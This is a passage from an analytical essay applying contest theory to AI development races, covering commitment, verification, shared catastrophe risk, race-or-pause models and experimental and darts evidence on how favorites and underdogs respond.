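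Nitzan (1994) summarizes Leininger's version in *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests*. In the only equilibrium, the weaker player moves first, and the two players together spend less than they would if they moved simultaneously. The weaker player may value the prize less, have less effective effort, or both. The players need no agreement to slow down, because each is acting in its own interest.

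This order of moves depends on the prize being fixed. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi find that when effort shrinks the prize, the players may choose to move at the same time, or the favorite may go first. If they do move in sequence, whoever goes first still commits to less effort than in the simultaneous game.

### Pledges to slow down and pledges to speed up

Suppose the laggard in capability is also the underdog, and that winning is worth $1 billion to it and $1.5 billion to the leader. If the laggard binds itself to the lower effort in the table before the leader decides, both developers slow down. If each has a fixed budget to split between speed and safety, the laggard moves about $73 million into safety and the leader about $27 million.

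The laggard gains only about $7 million from this, while the leader gains about $127 million. If outside monitoring or some other way of making the pledge binding costs the laggard more than it gains, the contest alone gives it no reason to go ahead. The leader could pay for the monitoring and still have a large net gain, so it may have to fund this kind of pledge.

A leader who is the favorite has the opposite incentive. Given the choice, it would commit to speed, for example by ordering data centers that it could not profitably cancel. If it instead bound itself to an effort of 0.30, down from 0.36, the laggard would speed up slightly, from 0.240 to 0.248. Total effort would still fall, from 0.60 to 0.55, but the leader would lose about $18 million. A leader may accept that loss because it cares about safety or because a regulator requires it to, but an analyst should not expect it to do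 so for competitive advantage.

The roles change if the laggard is the favorite. In the earlier example, the leader has a head start of 0.1, and the laggard has 1.5 at stake to the leader's 1. In the simultaneous game, the leader's effort is 0.14 and the laggard's is 0.36. The leader now gains from a pledge of restraint. It would commit to about 0.07, and the laggard would ease off to 0.33 in response. An analyst therefore has to work out who is expected to win before predicting whether a developer will pledge speed or restraint, just as when predicting the response to a rule.

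In the laboratory, favorites who moved first did commit to extra effort, as Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, report.

### Commitments that can be undone

The first mover will want to change its effort once the rival has responded, because that effort is not the best response to the rival's choice. An underdog who pledged 0.167 would do better with 0.244 once the favorite has settled on 0.333, raising its payoff from 0.167 to 0.179. A favorite who committed to 0.5625 would want to cut back to 0.343 once the underdog had chosen 0.1875. If the rival expects such a change, it will not respond as the first mover hoped.

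Which of these commitments holds depends on whether a player can later raise or lower its effort. Romano and Yildirim study two-round games in which players see each other's first choices and can then increase their own effort but not reduce it. Much of the effort in an AI race is like this, since a developer can start another training run but cannot recover the computing power it used on the last one.

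In such a game, the favorite can credibly commit to high effort because it has already spent the effort, but the underdog can't credibly commit to restraint because it can add more later. If the underdog holds back at 0.167 in the first round, the favorite commits to 0.5625, and the underdog then raises its effort to 0.1875. This leaves the underdog with 0.0625, the worst payoff in the table. It can protect itself by putting in 0.24 early, because the favorite then does best to choose 0.36, as in the simultaneous game.

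With the prizes of 1.5 and 1, Romano and Yildirim's results allow any equilibrium in which the favorite's effort is between 0.36 and 0.5625 and the underdog makes its best response. Total effort is therefore between 0.60 and 0.75, and never as low as the 0.50 that results when the underdog commits first. This contradicts the prediction made by Baik and Shogren and by Leininger, because their models let each player act only once.

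Romano and Yildirim add that their method also works when players can reduce their first choices but not raise them. In this contest, that restriction reverses the result. The underdog would ignore a favorite's announcement of 0.5625 because the favorite could later cut back. But if the underdog announced a limit of 0.167, it could not exceed that limit, so the favorite could safely ease off to 0.333. A safety pledge is more likely to slow both developers if it sets a ceiling that its maker can lower but not raise. A statement of current plans leaves the laggard vulnerable because the developer that made it can later revise it upward.

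### Commitments that rivals have to check

A rival also has to see the commitment. In Morgan and Várdy's sequential contest, the second player can learn the first player's effort only by giving up some of its payoff. However small that loss, the equilibrium efforts are the same as in the simultaneous game, so moving first gives no advantage.

Suppose the favorite expects the underdog to pledge an effort of 0.167. The favorite then has no reason to pay to check. But if it will not check, the underdog can secretly choose 0.244 instead. The favorite can work this out too, so it does not ease off to 0.333. The same reasoning rules out every pair of efforts except 0.36 for the favorite and 0.24 for the underdog, where neither would gain from a secret change.

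The first player could make its effort worth checking by choosing it at random. Morgan and Várdy prove that it won't do this in a standard ratio-form contest, because one particular effort always gives it a higher payoff than any random mix of efforts.

The conclusion changes if the second player can observe results instead of effort. Morgan and Várdy compare a lobbying campaign, where a rival can find out how much a group has spent but not how well the money worked, with a long jump, where the second athlete sees the distance but not the effort. A jump depends partly on luck, so its length is useful to know even for someone who can predict the effort exactly. If observing the result is easy enough, the second player does so, and the first player keeps the full value of moving first.

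AI developers can observe some of a rival's results and some of its effort. A new AI model shows its maker's results, and rivals will test it whatever they believe about the maker's budget. A pledge to use less computing power concerns effort, which is harder to see from outside. The contest model suggests that a developer making such a pledge should bear the cost of proving it, so that its rival can verify it for free.

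Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, argues that Morgan and Várdy's result depends on making observation all or nothing. In Pelosse's model, the second player can buy a more or less accurate signal of the first player's effort. In one equilibrium, a favorite who moves first randomizes its effort, the rival buys some information, and the favorite earns more than it would if the rival could see everything for free. This restores the value of commitment for a favorite. It gives less reason to expect restraint, because the result doesn't cover an underdog who moves first.

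### Equal rivals

Dixit finds that equals gain nothing from a small commitment. Possajennikov proves that the same is true of large commitments in ratio-form contests where returns to effort do not increase. In the earlier election, where each party nets 25, a party that committed to 16 or 36 would net only 24 after its rival responded.

Baye and Shin (1999) found exceptions. Possajennikov reports that they show a player can gain by committing to an effort slightly different from its equilibrium effort when the exponent in Tullock's formula is above √2 (about 1.41) and no more than 2. Increasing returns also make a large commitment attractive. If the exponent is 1.5 in the election example, each party spends 37.5 in the simultaneous game and nets 12.5. If one party moves first and commits to 53, its rival can't break even at any level of spending, so the rival gives up and the first party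 nets 47.

Two evenly matched developers have no competitive reason to commit to a level of effort in advance if doubling a developer's effort at most doubles its weight in the contest. If weight grows sufficiently faster than effort, each has a strong reason to commit to a large effort before the other does.

### More than two developers

Dixit showed that a player gains by committing to extra effort when it has several rivals and none of them has a better than even chance of winning. In a lottery contest among three equal labs for a prize of 1, each lab makes an effort of 0.222 and nets 0.111 if all three choose at the same time. If one lab can commit first, it chooses 0.375, the other two cut back to 0.1875 each, and the first lab nets 0.125. Total effort rises from 0.67 to 0.75. If the first lab instead pledged to hold its effort to 0.15, the others would each increase theirs to 0.235,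 and the first lab would net only 0.092.

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) solves the lottery contest for any number of identical players who move one at a time or in groups, with each group seeing the total effort so far. Earlier players make more effort and earn more than later ones. If the three labs move one at a time, their efforts are 0.359, 0.263 and 0.167, for a total of 0.79. Their payoffs are 0.096, 0.070 and 0.045, so even the first lab earns less than in the simultaneous game. Each lab makes extra effort to discourage those after it, but the resulting drop in their effort never fully offsets the increase. *Sequential rent seeking* (Glazer and Hassin, 2000) also finds that moving in sequence reduces the players' combined profits, but in its analysis earlier players do not always earn more than later ones.

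Letting players see each other's effort can raise total effort more than adding competitors does. Hinnosaar calculates that 5 players moving in sequence exert more total effort than 24 moving at once, and that 14 in sequence exert more than 16,000 at once. A contest designer who wants the most total effort should therefore disclose everything, and one who wants the least should disclose nothing.

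An underdog's pledge to slow down works only if its rival can see it, but among several similar labs, publishing how much each has spent encourages the early spenders to spend more. A regulator might publish whether each lab is within its limit but keep the amounts confidential. Hinnosaar's players are identical and act only once each, so the result on publishing spending provides little evidence about a field with one dominant lab.

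When three labs differ in strength, the size of the gaps affects whether any of them holds back early. In *Three-player contests with a potential inactive player*, Baik and Lee (2024) let three unequal players choose whether to act early or late. They cite Baik and colleagues (2022), who showed that all three act early if the differences are moderate, so the restraint found with two players disappears. Baik and Lee study contests in which the weakest player would drop out if everyone moved at once, as a lab with a prize of 1 would against rivals with prizes of 3 and 2. If the gaps are large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the strongest player waits while the other two act early, and another in which only the second-strongest acts early. Total effort is lower in both than in the simultaneous game. A third lab need not prevent early restraint if it is too weak to be a serious competitor.

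## Adding the risk of a shared catastrophe

So far, moving faster has only required more money, chips or staff, and the worst outcome has been losing the race. But a developer that moves faster may also raise the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize for everyone, which changes how it responds to its rival. If this risk is the only downside of speed and a catastrophe is no worse than losing, each side slows down when the other does, whoever is ahead. The underdog can again respond to a slowing rival by speeding up if the financial cost of speed is larger relative to the risk, or if a catastrophe would be much worse than losing.

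### Paying in money and paying in risk

Let S be the chance that no catastrophe occurs. If a catastrophe destroys the prize, player 1's expected payoff is

V₁p₁S − c₁e₁

Suppose that each side's speed adds its own separate hazard, so S = exp(−h₁(e₁) − h₂(e₂)), where both hazards rise with effort. Player 1's best effort satisfies

V₁ · ∂(p₁S)/∂e₁ = c₁

The sign of its response is the sign of the payoff's cross-partial, V₁ · ∂²(p₁S)/∂e₁∂e₂. For any positive quantity Q,

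∂²Q/∂e₁∂e₂ = (∂Q/∂e₁)(∂Q/∂e₂)/Q + Q · ∂²ln Q/∂e₁∂e₂

Setting Q = p₁S and using the condition for the best effort to replace V₁ · ∂Q/∂e₁ with c₁ gives

∂²u₁/∂e₁∂e₂ = c₁ · ∂ln(p₁S)/∂e₂ + V₁p₁S · ∂²ln p₁/∂e₁∂e₂

The last term contains no cross-partial of ln S because ln S is a sum of separate parts for the two players.

The first term is negative because player 1 is less likely to win the prize when the rival speeds up, so the prize justifies less spending. The second term is positive in every ratio-form contest. Player 1's lower chance of winning means it has less to lose from a catastrophe, so it is more willing to accept risk in exchange for speed.

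If there is no risk, S is 1 and the two terms add up to V₁ times the cross-partial of p₁, so the signs are the same as Dixit's. If money costs nothing, only the positive term is left, and both players view efforts as complements.

As a numerical check, consider a lottery contest in which speed costs no money and S = exp(−e₁ − 3e₂), so that a unit of player 2's speed is three times as dangerous as a unit of player 1's. The equilibrium efforts are 0.366 for player 1 and 0.211 for player 2, which makes player 1 the favorite, with a 63% chance of winning if both survive. The slope of each player's best response is p²/(1 − p²), where p is its own chance of winning, or about +0.67 for the favorite and +0.15 for the underdog. If a rule cut the favorite's effort to 0.266, the underdog would reduce its own to 0.193. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 63% to 57%, compared with 59% if the underdog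 did not respond.

The risk is so high because neither player has anything to lose except its chance at the prize. Safer technology would not reduce the risk in this example. If safety research halved the hazard from each unit of speed, both players would go twice as fast, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 63%.

Real developers pay in both money and risk. Let m be money's share of the cost of one more unit of effort. In the lottery contest, if each unit of player 2's effort adds h₂ to the hazard, player 1 views efforts as complements when

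m · [1 + h₂(e₁ + e₂)] < e₁/e₂

If the rival's speed adds little risk, a player slows down when its rival does as long as money's share of the cost is smaller than the player's odds of winning. An underdog with a 25% chance of winning has odds of one to three, so money must make up less than a third of the cost. If the rival's speed is very dangerous and money is the main cost, even a favorite may slow down when its rival speeds up, because it would be spending heavily on a prize that will probably be destroyed.

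In the lottery contest without risk, equal rivals have response slopes of zero, so neither has reason to react to a small change in the other's effort. Adding any shared risk makes their efforts complements if their speed is equally dangerous, which gives each some reason to slow down when the other does.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

The example treated losing and catastrophe as equally bad, but for most people catastrophe is worse. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind with an atomic bomb.

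To allow for this, let L₁ be how much better it is for player 1 to lose safely than to suffer a catastrophe, and let V₁ be the extra value of winning. If speed costs only risk, the expected payoff is S(V₁p₁ + L₁), and in a ratio-form contest player 1 views efforts as complements when

p₁² > (L₁/V₁)(1 − 2p₁)

A favorite always meets this condition, because the right-hand side is negative when p₁ is above one half. An underdog meets it only if losing safely is not too valuable:

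| Underdog's chance of winning | Follows its rival's restraint if L/V is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.80 |
| 45% | 2.03 |

An underdog with a 25% chance of winning therefore follows its rival only if losing safely is worth less than about an eighth of the extra value of winning. As L grows, the responses regain the signs they have in Dixit's model. A player with a lot to lose whoever wins is harmed by added risk nearly equally whatever its odds, so risk affects its choices much as having to spend money would. The condition also holds with more than two players. For three equal labs, it gives the threshold in Gan's model, which is a prize worth three times what a lab keeps whoever wins.

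A government that sees losing as almost as bad as extinction has a small L. It is more likely to match its rival's restraint than a government that finds losing tolerable, but it also takes far greater risks to begin with. In the lottery contest with separate hazards, two equal developers face a 63% chance of catastrophe if losing is as bad as catastrophe, 28% if L equals V, and 5% if L is ten times V.

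### How far two firms push the technology

In the stopping game in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two identical firms advance their technology at the same speed and cannot restart once they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The only drawback to advancing is the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. This risk lasts while at least one firm is still advancing, and the level of the more advanced technology determines its size.

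Their main assumption about competition is log-supermodularity, which means that a better technology at the rival never reduces the percentage by which a firm's profit grows when its own technology improves. Equivalently, the second term in the derivation above is not negative. The assumption holds when firms divide a market according to a ratio-form contest. It fails for underdogs if the payoff for losing is large enough, as the table shows. This failure matters less here because a firm that continues after its rival has stopped is the leader, and leaders in such a contest still meet the condition.

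If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the final level of technology lies between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Any technology the rival has only strengthens the firm's incentive to continue, so the last firm never stops before this point. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it were tied with its rival and knew the rival had just stopped. Beyond this point, a firm that stops can count on the other to stop too, so neither has a reason to keep going.

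One of the paper's examples shows how far apart these bounds can be. Each firm's market share depends on its technological lead, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. With the paper's illustrative values, firms stop at a technology level of 1.0 if shares are always equal, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22%. With moderate competition for market share, they stop between 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance by then is between 44% and 78%.

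In the competitive case, a firm continues to about level 2.8 if its rival stops at 2, and to about 2.3 if its rival stops at 1. So when the rival stops one unit earlier, the leader stops about half a unit earlier. If market share is sensitive enough to a lead, there is an equilibrium in which one firm deliberately stops first and accepts second place because this makes the other stop earlier. That firm is in a similar position to the underdog who gains by committing to less effort.

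Stopping first is harder when the rival may not notice or may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study both problems in a more dangerous setting, where each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other would too. With the paper's illustrative values, when each firm is certain that the other is rational, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average.

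Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop does more damage. Suppose news takes two periods to arrive on average, and each firm thinks its rival might never stop. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever. Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as that probability rises, and at 50% two rational firms race forever at most 4% of the time.

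These levels of trust are low because the assumed danger is extreme, with a disaster expected within about one period, so they are not estimates for AI. They do show how large the earlier reversal from faster news can be. At a trust level of about 8%, firms can stop together if news takes three periods on average to arrive, cannot if it takes one, and can again if it takes half a period.

This assumes that the risk ends when both firms stop. If existing systems remain dangerous, when the firms stop depends on how fast the risk is growing. Fudenberg and Koh find that a uniform increase in the risk then makes the race longer. Firms that already live with a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so they lose less from a little more risk. An AI developer that believes disaster is likely whatever it does may therefore be harder to slow down than one that thinks the technology is still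 mostly safe.

### When only the frontier is dangerous

If each competitor's system can cause a catastrophe on its own, a laggard adds to the risk by moving faster, but if only the most advanced or least restricted system can cause one, the laggard can catch up without adding any risk.

Polborn studies an extreme form of this. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. If the loosest choice exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. A player with tighter restrictions than its rival can relax them to the rival's level without making a catastrophe more likely, so it does. In every equilibrium without randomization, all players therefore choose the same restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others.

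The player who cares more about winning determines how loose those restrictions are. Suppose the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, and the contest is fairly decisive, with an exponent of 3 in Tullock's formula. Measured against losing safely, player 1's gain from winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and player 2's is a fiftieth. In the safest equilibrium, both accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If both valued winning as little as player 2 does, they would accept only 1.5%.

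The effect of a rule depends on which player it restrains. If it holds player 1, the more eager player, to a level with a 3% risk, player 2 tightens its restrictions to the same level, because exceeding it would add more risk than the better odds of winning are worth. If the rule instead holds player 2 to the 1.5% level, player 1 also becomes more careful, but only until the risk falls to about 2.8%, and it wins 88% of the time.

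These figures describe the best case. It is also always an equilibrium for both players to choose the loosest possible restrictions, since a player whose rival has removed every safeguard gains no safety by keeping its own.

Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two players when winning is worth no more than the harm from a catastrophe. With three players like player 1, the risk falls from 6.7% to 6.1%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat two rivals than one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who include Polborn, find that splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk. In their model, the firms share a fixed pool of resources, and splitting the industry moves resources from safety to speed. The effect of an extra competitor therefore depends on whether it brings its own resources or divides up existing ones.

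If loosening restrictions also costs money, a player who cares much less about winning may stay behind the frontier, where its own speed adds no risk. If the leader slows down, this player has a better chance of winning a prize that is more likely to survive, so it speeds up. The underdog therefore treats efforts as substitutes even though the race is dangerous.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. In what they call the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader may pause until safety knowledge catches up, or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Once the laggard catches up with the leader, both firms advance at the same rate as safety knowledge.

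This arrangement depends partly on the laggard going at full speed, which adds no danger while it is behind. The laggard closes the gap both when the two firms are on their way to a safe pace and when it will never slow down, so an observer can't conclude from the narrowing gap alone that the leader's restraint has failed.

Whether the firms race or keep to a safe pace depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms whose capabilities start level with safety cannot keep to a safe pace in any equilibrium where their speeds depend only on current capabilities and safety. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, always racing is not an equilibrium. Between these values, racing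 and keeping to a safe pace are both possible.

In the paper's example, the limits are 0.5 and 1.0 and the hazard is 0.9. Keeping pace with safety gives each firm a payoff of 0.40, while racing from the same position gives 0.34, so both would prefer the safe pace. But against a rival that always races, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets a slightly lower payoff than one that keeps going. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain. But if safety is already far behind, waiting for it may reduce the leader's payoff so much that it races forever.

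### Two countries that can race or pause

In the race-or-pause model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe causes harm C. Whether a catastrophe happens depends only on the winner's AI, which is safe if the winner paused and safe with probability s if the winner raced. The paper sets s at 0.85, based on surveys of AI researchers.

Let p be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Racing against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ is the uncertainty parameter. If the rival pauses, a country prefers to pause when

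C > W(1 − p)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

If the rival races, it prefers to pause when

C > sW(1 − p)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Each country has its own p, so the two formulas give four thresholds. With the largest possible winner's advantage, W = 1, and σ = 0.10, they are:

| Who pauses, and when | Lead of 0.10: C must exceed | Lead of 0.20: C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 0.39 | 0 |
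| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | 13.42 | 16.38 |

If both countries face the same choice by their rival, the potential catastrophe must always be worse to make the laggard pause than to make the leader pause. Both formulas contain 1 − p, the country's chance of losing, which is larger for the laggard, so the laggard has more to gain from racing.

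With a lead of 0.10, both countries race if C is below 2.79. The leader would join a mutual pause at a much lower C, but it cannot expect the laggard to pause. Between 2.79 and 4.31, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. Above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too.

The middle range is a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their remarks fit the middle range, though public statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

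Although being ahead changes all four thresholds, it does not change the direction of either country's response. Pausing is a complement for a country if it needs a lower cost of catastrophe to pause when its rival also pauses. Dividing the second formula's main term by the first's leaves s · exp(B), because W and the chance of losing cancel. The threshold is therefore lower against a paused rival exactly when

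s > exp(−B)

This condition is the same for the leader and the laggard. At σ = 0.10, exp(−B) is 0.22, well below 0.85, so both countries are more willing to pause if the other does. The condition fails only when σ is above about 0.92. When σ is that high, racing against a paused rival improves a country's odds by less than 18%, and a lead of 0.10 gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning.

A pause is worth more to the leader when the laggard also pauses. With a lead of 0.10, if the laggard pauses, pausing instead of racing lowers the leader's chance of winning by 19 percentage points and removes a 14% risk of catastrophe. If the laggard races, pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning by 35 points and reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 6 points, from 15% to 9%, because the laggard may win with an unsafe system.

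This result doesn't contradict the earlier condition under which an underdog speeds up when its rival slows down. That condition assumed each side's speed was dangerous whoever won, whereas here a side's corner-cutting is dangerous only if that side wins. A laggard that is unlikely to win is therefore also unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

However, a laggard may still race after the leader pauses if the lead is large. With a lead of 0.20 and C between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races even though the leader has paused. The paper calls this outcome "Subversion". The leader is willing to pause because it still has a 62% chance of winning. The laggard races because racing raises its chance from 12% to 38%, and the catastrophe is not bad enough to deter it. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

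This range exists only if the leader's odds when both countries make the same choice exceed s · exp(B). At σ = 0.10, the lead must be more than about 0.13, which is almost the whole boost from racing. A laggard that races after the leader pauses has not necessarily sped up in response, because in this range it would have raced anyway.

Lower stakes or more uncertainty makes pausing easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a laggard with a gap of 0.10 joins a pause when the harm from a catastrophe reaches 1.65, rather than 2.79. If the advantage stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.20, the laggard joins at 1.19, because racing is less likely to change who wins. The paper argues that governments and the public increasingly regard uncontrolled AI as harmful, and cites expert statements, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't measure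 how any government would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race, which the thresholds depend on.

A coordination problem can also arise when neither side is ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that can continue at their current pace or accelerate. If the countries believe the risk outweighs the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but both may still accelerate.

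The risk restrains a developer only if the developer's own choice affects it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting its rival move first. If the developer would suffer the same catastrophe either way, a worse catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. Much of the disagreement about whether fear will slow a race is therefore about whether one side's restraint makes the outcome safer when the other side continues.

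### Laggards that gamble

Early work on AI races focused on safety rather than on the direction of each side's response. The 2016 model in which capability minus safety decides the race began as a technical report, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). According to the report, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about rivals can also increase it. Later papers took from this model the idea that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level.

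In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a close race can also be the safer one. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or try to deploy a version it already knows how to build. Its most powerful version is the most likely to win but the most likely to cause a disaster. A less powerful version is safer because the state understands it better, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, which measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

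A laggard has only crude technology, so deploying anything is dangerous. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, while deploying gives it a 19% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Its loss from waiting is e, and its expected loss from deploying is 0.11 + 0.70e, so it deploys if e is above about 0.37. If its technology had almost no chance of success, it would not deploy at any level of enmity.

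The full model also includes the leader's choices and the chance of catching up, but the main result has the same form. For suitable values of the disaster risks and the speed of progress, the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie if the product of enmity and the chance that the laggard's attempt ends the race exceeds a threshold. This happens because the laggard gambles while behind but becomes more careful once it catches up, when it can get the same performance more safely. If the product is below the threshold but not close to zero, the laggard waits while behind, and the danger rises when it catches up and both states deploy.

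A policy that slows the leader can therefore increase or reduce the laggard's risk-taking. It may give a laggard with no real chance a reason to start taking risks. If a capable laggard is already taking big risks, the policy may help it catch up and become more careful. The effect depends on the size of the gap as well as on who is ahead, so the same reduction in the gap can have opposite effects in two races.

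The leader may also respond to a gambling laggard by taking more risk, because winning quickly ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. The leader in Dixit's contest does not have this reason to speed up when the laggard does. The reason also disappears when Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but their main results still hold.

Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous, because states respond by deploying more powerful versions. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back while it is behind. Above 20%, the leader holds back too, and if the laggard catches up, both choose safer versions. A safety improvement that reduces the risk from 21% to 16% could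 therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster. Once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so states that fail to coordinate on it could face more danger. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, which makes the difference between a gap and a tie sharper than it would be in practice. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could in principle reduce the danger by helping a gambling laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never makes a disaster more likely, whereas changing the gap can raise or lower the risk, depending on how capable the laggard is.

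## Evidence from experiments and real contests

Dixit's result predicts that a favorite will raise or lower its effort when the underdog does, and that an underdog will cut its effort when the favorite raises its own, and vice versa. To test this directly, researchers need one player's effort to change for reasons unrelated to the other player, and they need to measure the responses of favorites and underdogs separately. Experiments in which one player sees the other's effort before choosing their own come closest to this.

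Many studies instead compare how hard people work in even and uneven contests. This is weaker evidence, because an uneven contest changes more than the rival's effort. Suppose two players in a lottery contest each value the prize at 2, so each makes an effort of 0.5. If they instead value it at 3 and 1, the weaker player's effort falls to 0.188. The weaker player now has less to gain and would have cut effort to 0.207 even if the rival had stayed at 0.5, so only about 6% of the fall is a response to the rival's extra effort.

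### Players who see the first move

In Shogren and Baik's experiment, underdogs often chose the best response to the effort they saw the favorite make. Total spending was also significantly higher than in the equilibrium where both sides move at once, as the theory of commitment predicts when the favorite moves first. The underdogs' choices are better evidence for the theory than the higher spending, because the favorites' extra spending may not have been strategic. People in contest experiments usually spend too much even when they can't commit. The experiment also doesn't show how a favorite responds to an underdog.

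*Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information* (Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista) measured how second movers responded in both positions. In the experiment, 176 students played 30 rounds of a lottery contest in which the second player saw the first player's spending before choosing their own. In one version, the prize was worth 500 points to both players. In the other two, each player's prize was a random amount between 100 and 900 points, which the rival knew in only one of them.

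For a second mover with a prize of 500, the best response peaks when the first mover spends 125. Brookins and colleagues estimated 17 response curves for players with different prizes and information, and most had the hump shape that theory predicts.

The predicted amounts were much less accurate. When both prizes were 500, first movers spent an average of 251 in the last 15 rounds, twice the predicted 125. The best response to 251 is about 103, but second movers spent an average of 208. They cut back too little when the first mover spent heavily, and they exceeded their best response by more when their own prize was larger.

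Individual players also seem to have followed simpler rules than the average curves suggest. In the version with equal prizes, about a quarter of second movers' choices left them with at most a 10% chance of winning, usually because they spent nothing. Another quarter matched the first mover exactly or spent slightly more. If the first mover cut its spending from 250 to 125, a player who always matches would do the same, while the best response would be to increase spending from about 103 to 125. A player who had been spending nothing might start to spend. So even if the average response fits the theory, an analyst can't assume that a particular rival will behave like the average.

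First movers with equal prizes also spent less with practice, averaging 452 points in the first 15 rounds and 251 in the last 15. Across all versions, first movers spent about 36 points less after winning a round than after losing one. This suggests that they were adjusting by trial and error, but AI developers are unlikely to get 15 rounds to practice.

### Spending more than the theory predicts

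Overspending is one of the most common findings in contest experiments. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed a sample of these experiments and found that in the median experiment, players spent 72% more than the equilibrium prediction. Players in identical positions also behaved very differently. Possible explanations include mistakes, misjudged probabilities, concern about how the other player does, and enjoyment of winning itself.

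Whether overspending affects Dixit's result depends on why players overspend. If people enjoy winning, the prize is worth more to them than its cash value. In the lottery contest with prizes of 3 and 1, if winning brings each player an extra benefit worth 1, the prizes are effectively 4 and 2, and total effort rises from 0.75 to 1.33. This 78% increase is close to Sheremeta's median. The favorite's response slope falls from +1 to +0.5, and the underdog's shrinks from −1/3 to −1/4. Both slopes keep their signs but move closer to zero, because adding the same benefit to both prizes makes the players more equal.

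If each player instead overvalues the prize by the same percentage, effort rises but the slopes stay the same. Only a different kind of behavior, such as matching the rival's effort regardless of the odds, would change the signs of the slopes. The predicted direction of a response is therefore more reliable than its predicted size.

### Skill gaps in professional darts

In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional darts matches from 2010 to 2020. Darts suits the question because opponents do not interfere with each other's throws. Players race to score 501 points in each game. Brox and Goller measured performance by a player's average score per three darts over the first nine darts of each game, when the best strategy is almost always to score as much as possible.

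The skill gap is the stronger player's scoring average over the previous two years divided by the weaker player's. Tournaments draw many of the pairings at random, and the analysis compares each player's performances against different opponents, accounting for differences between tournaments and rounds. When the gap was one standard deviation (about 5%) larger, the underdog scored about 0.75 points less per three darts and the favorite about 0.25 points more. For comparison, the two players in a match differed by about 5 points on average.

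The underdog's drop fits Dixit's result, since facing a stronger opponent is much like facing one who makes more effort. The favorite's improvement doesn't fit, because by the same reasoning a favorite who draws a weaker opponent should ease off. Favorites scored higher mainly in the first half of the match, where the effect was about 0.6 points, and there was no clear effect in the second half. Only the better-ranked players showed a significant improvement.

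Brox and Goller suggest that favorites may choke under pressure in close matches, or may dread losing to a much weaker opponent. The first explanation is compatible with Dixit's result, because a nervous player can try harder and still throw worse. The data measure scores, not effort, so they can't settle the question. But they show that a strong competitor's performance need not decline when its rival is weak, so a leading AI developer might not slow down when its challenger does.

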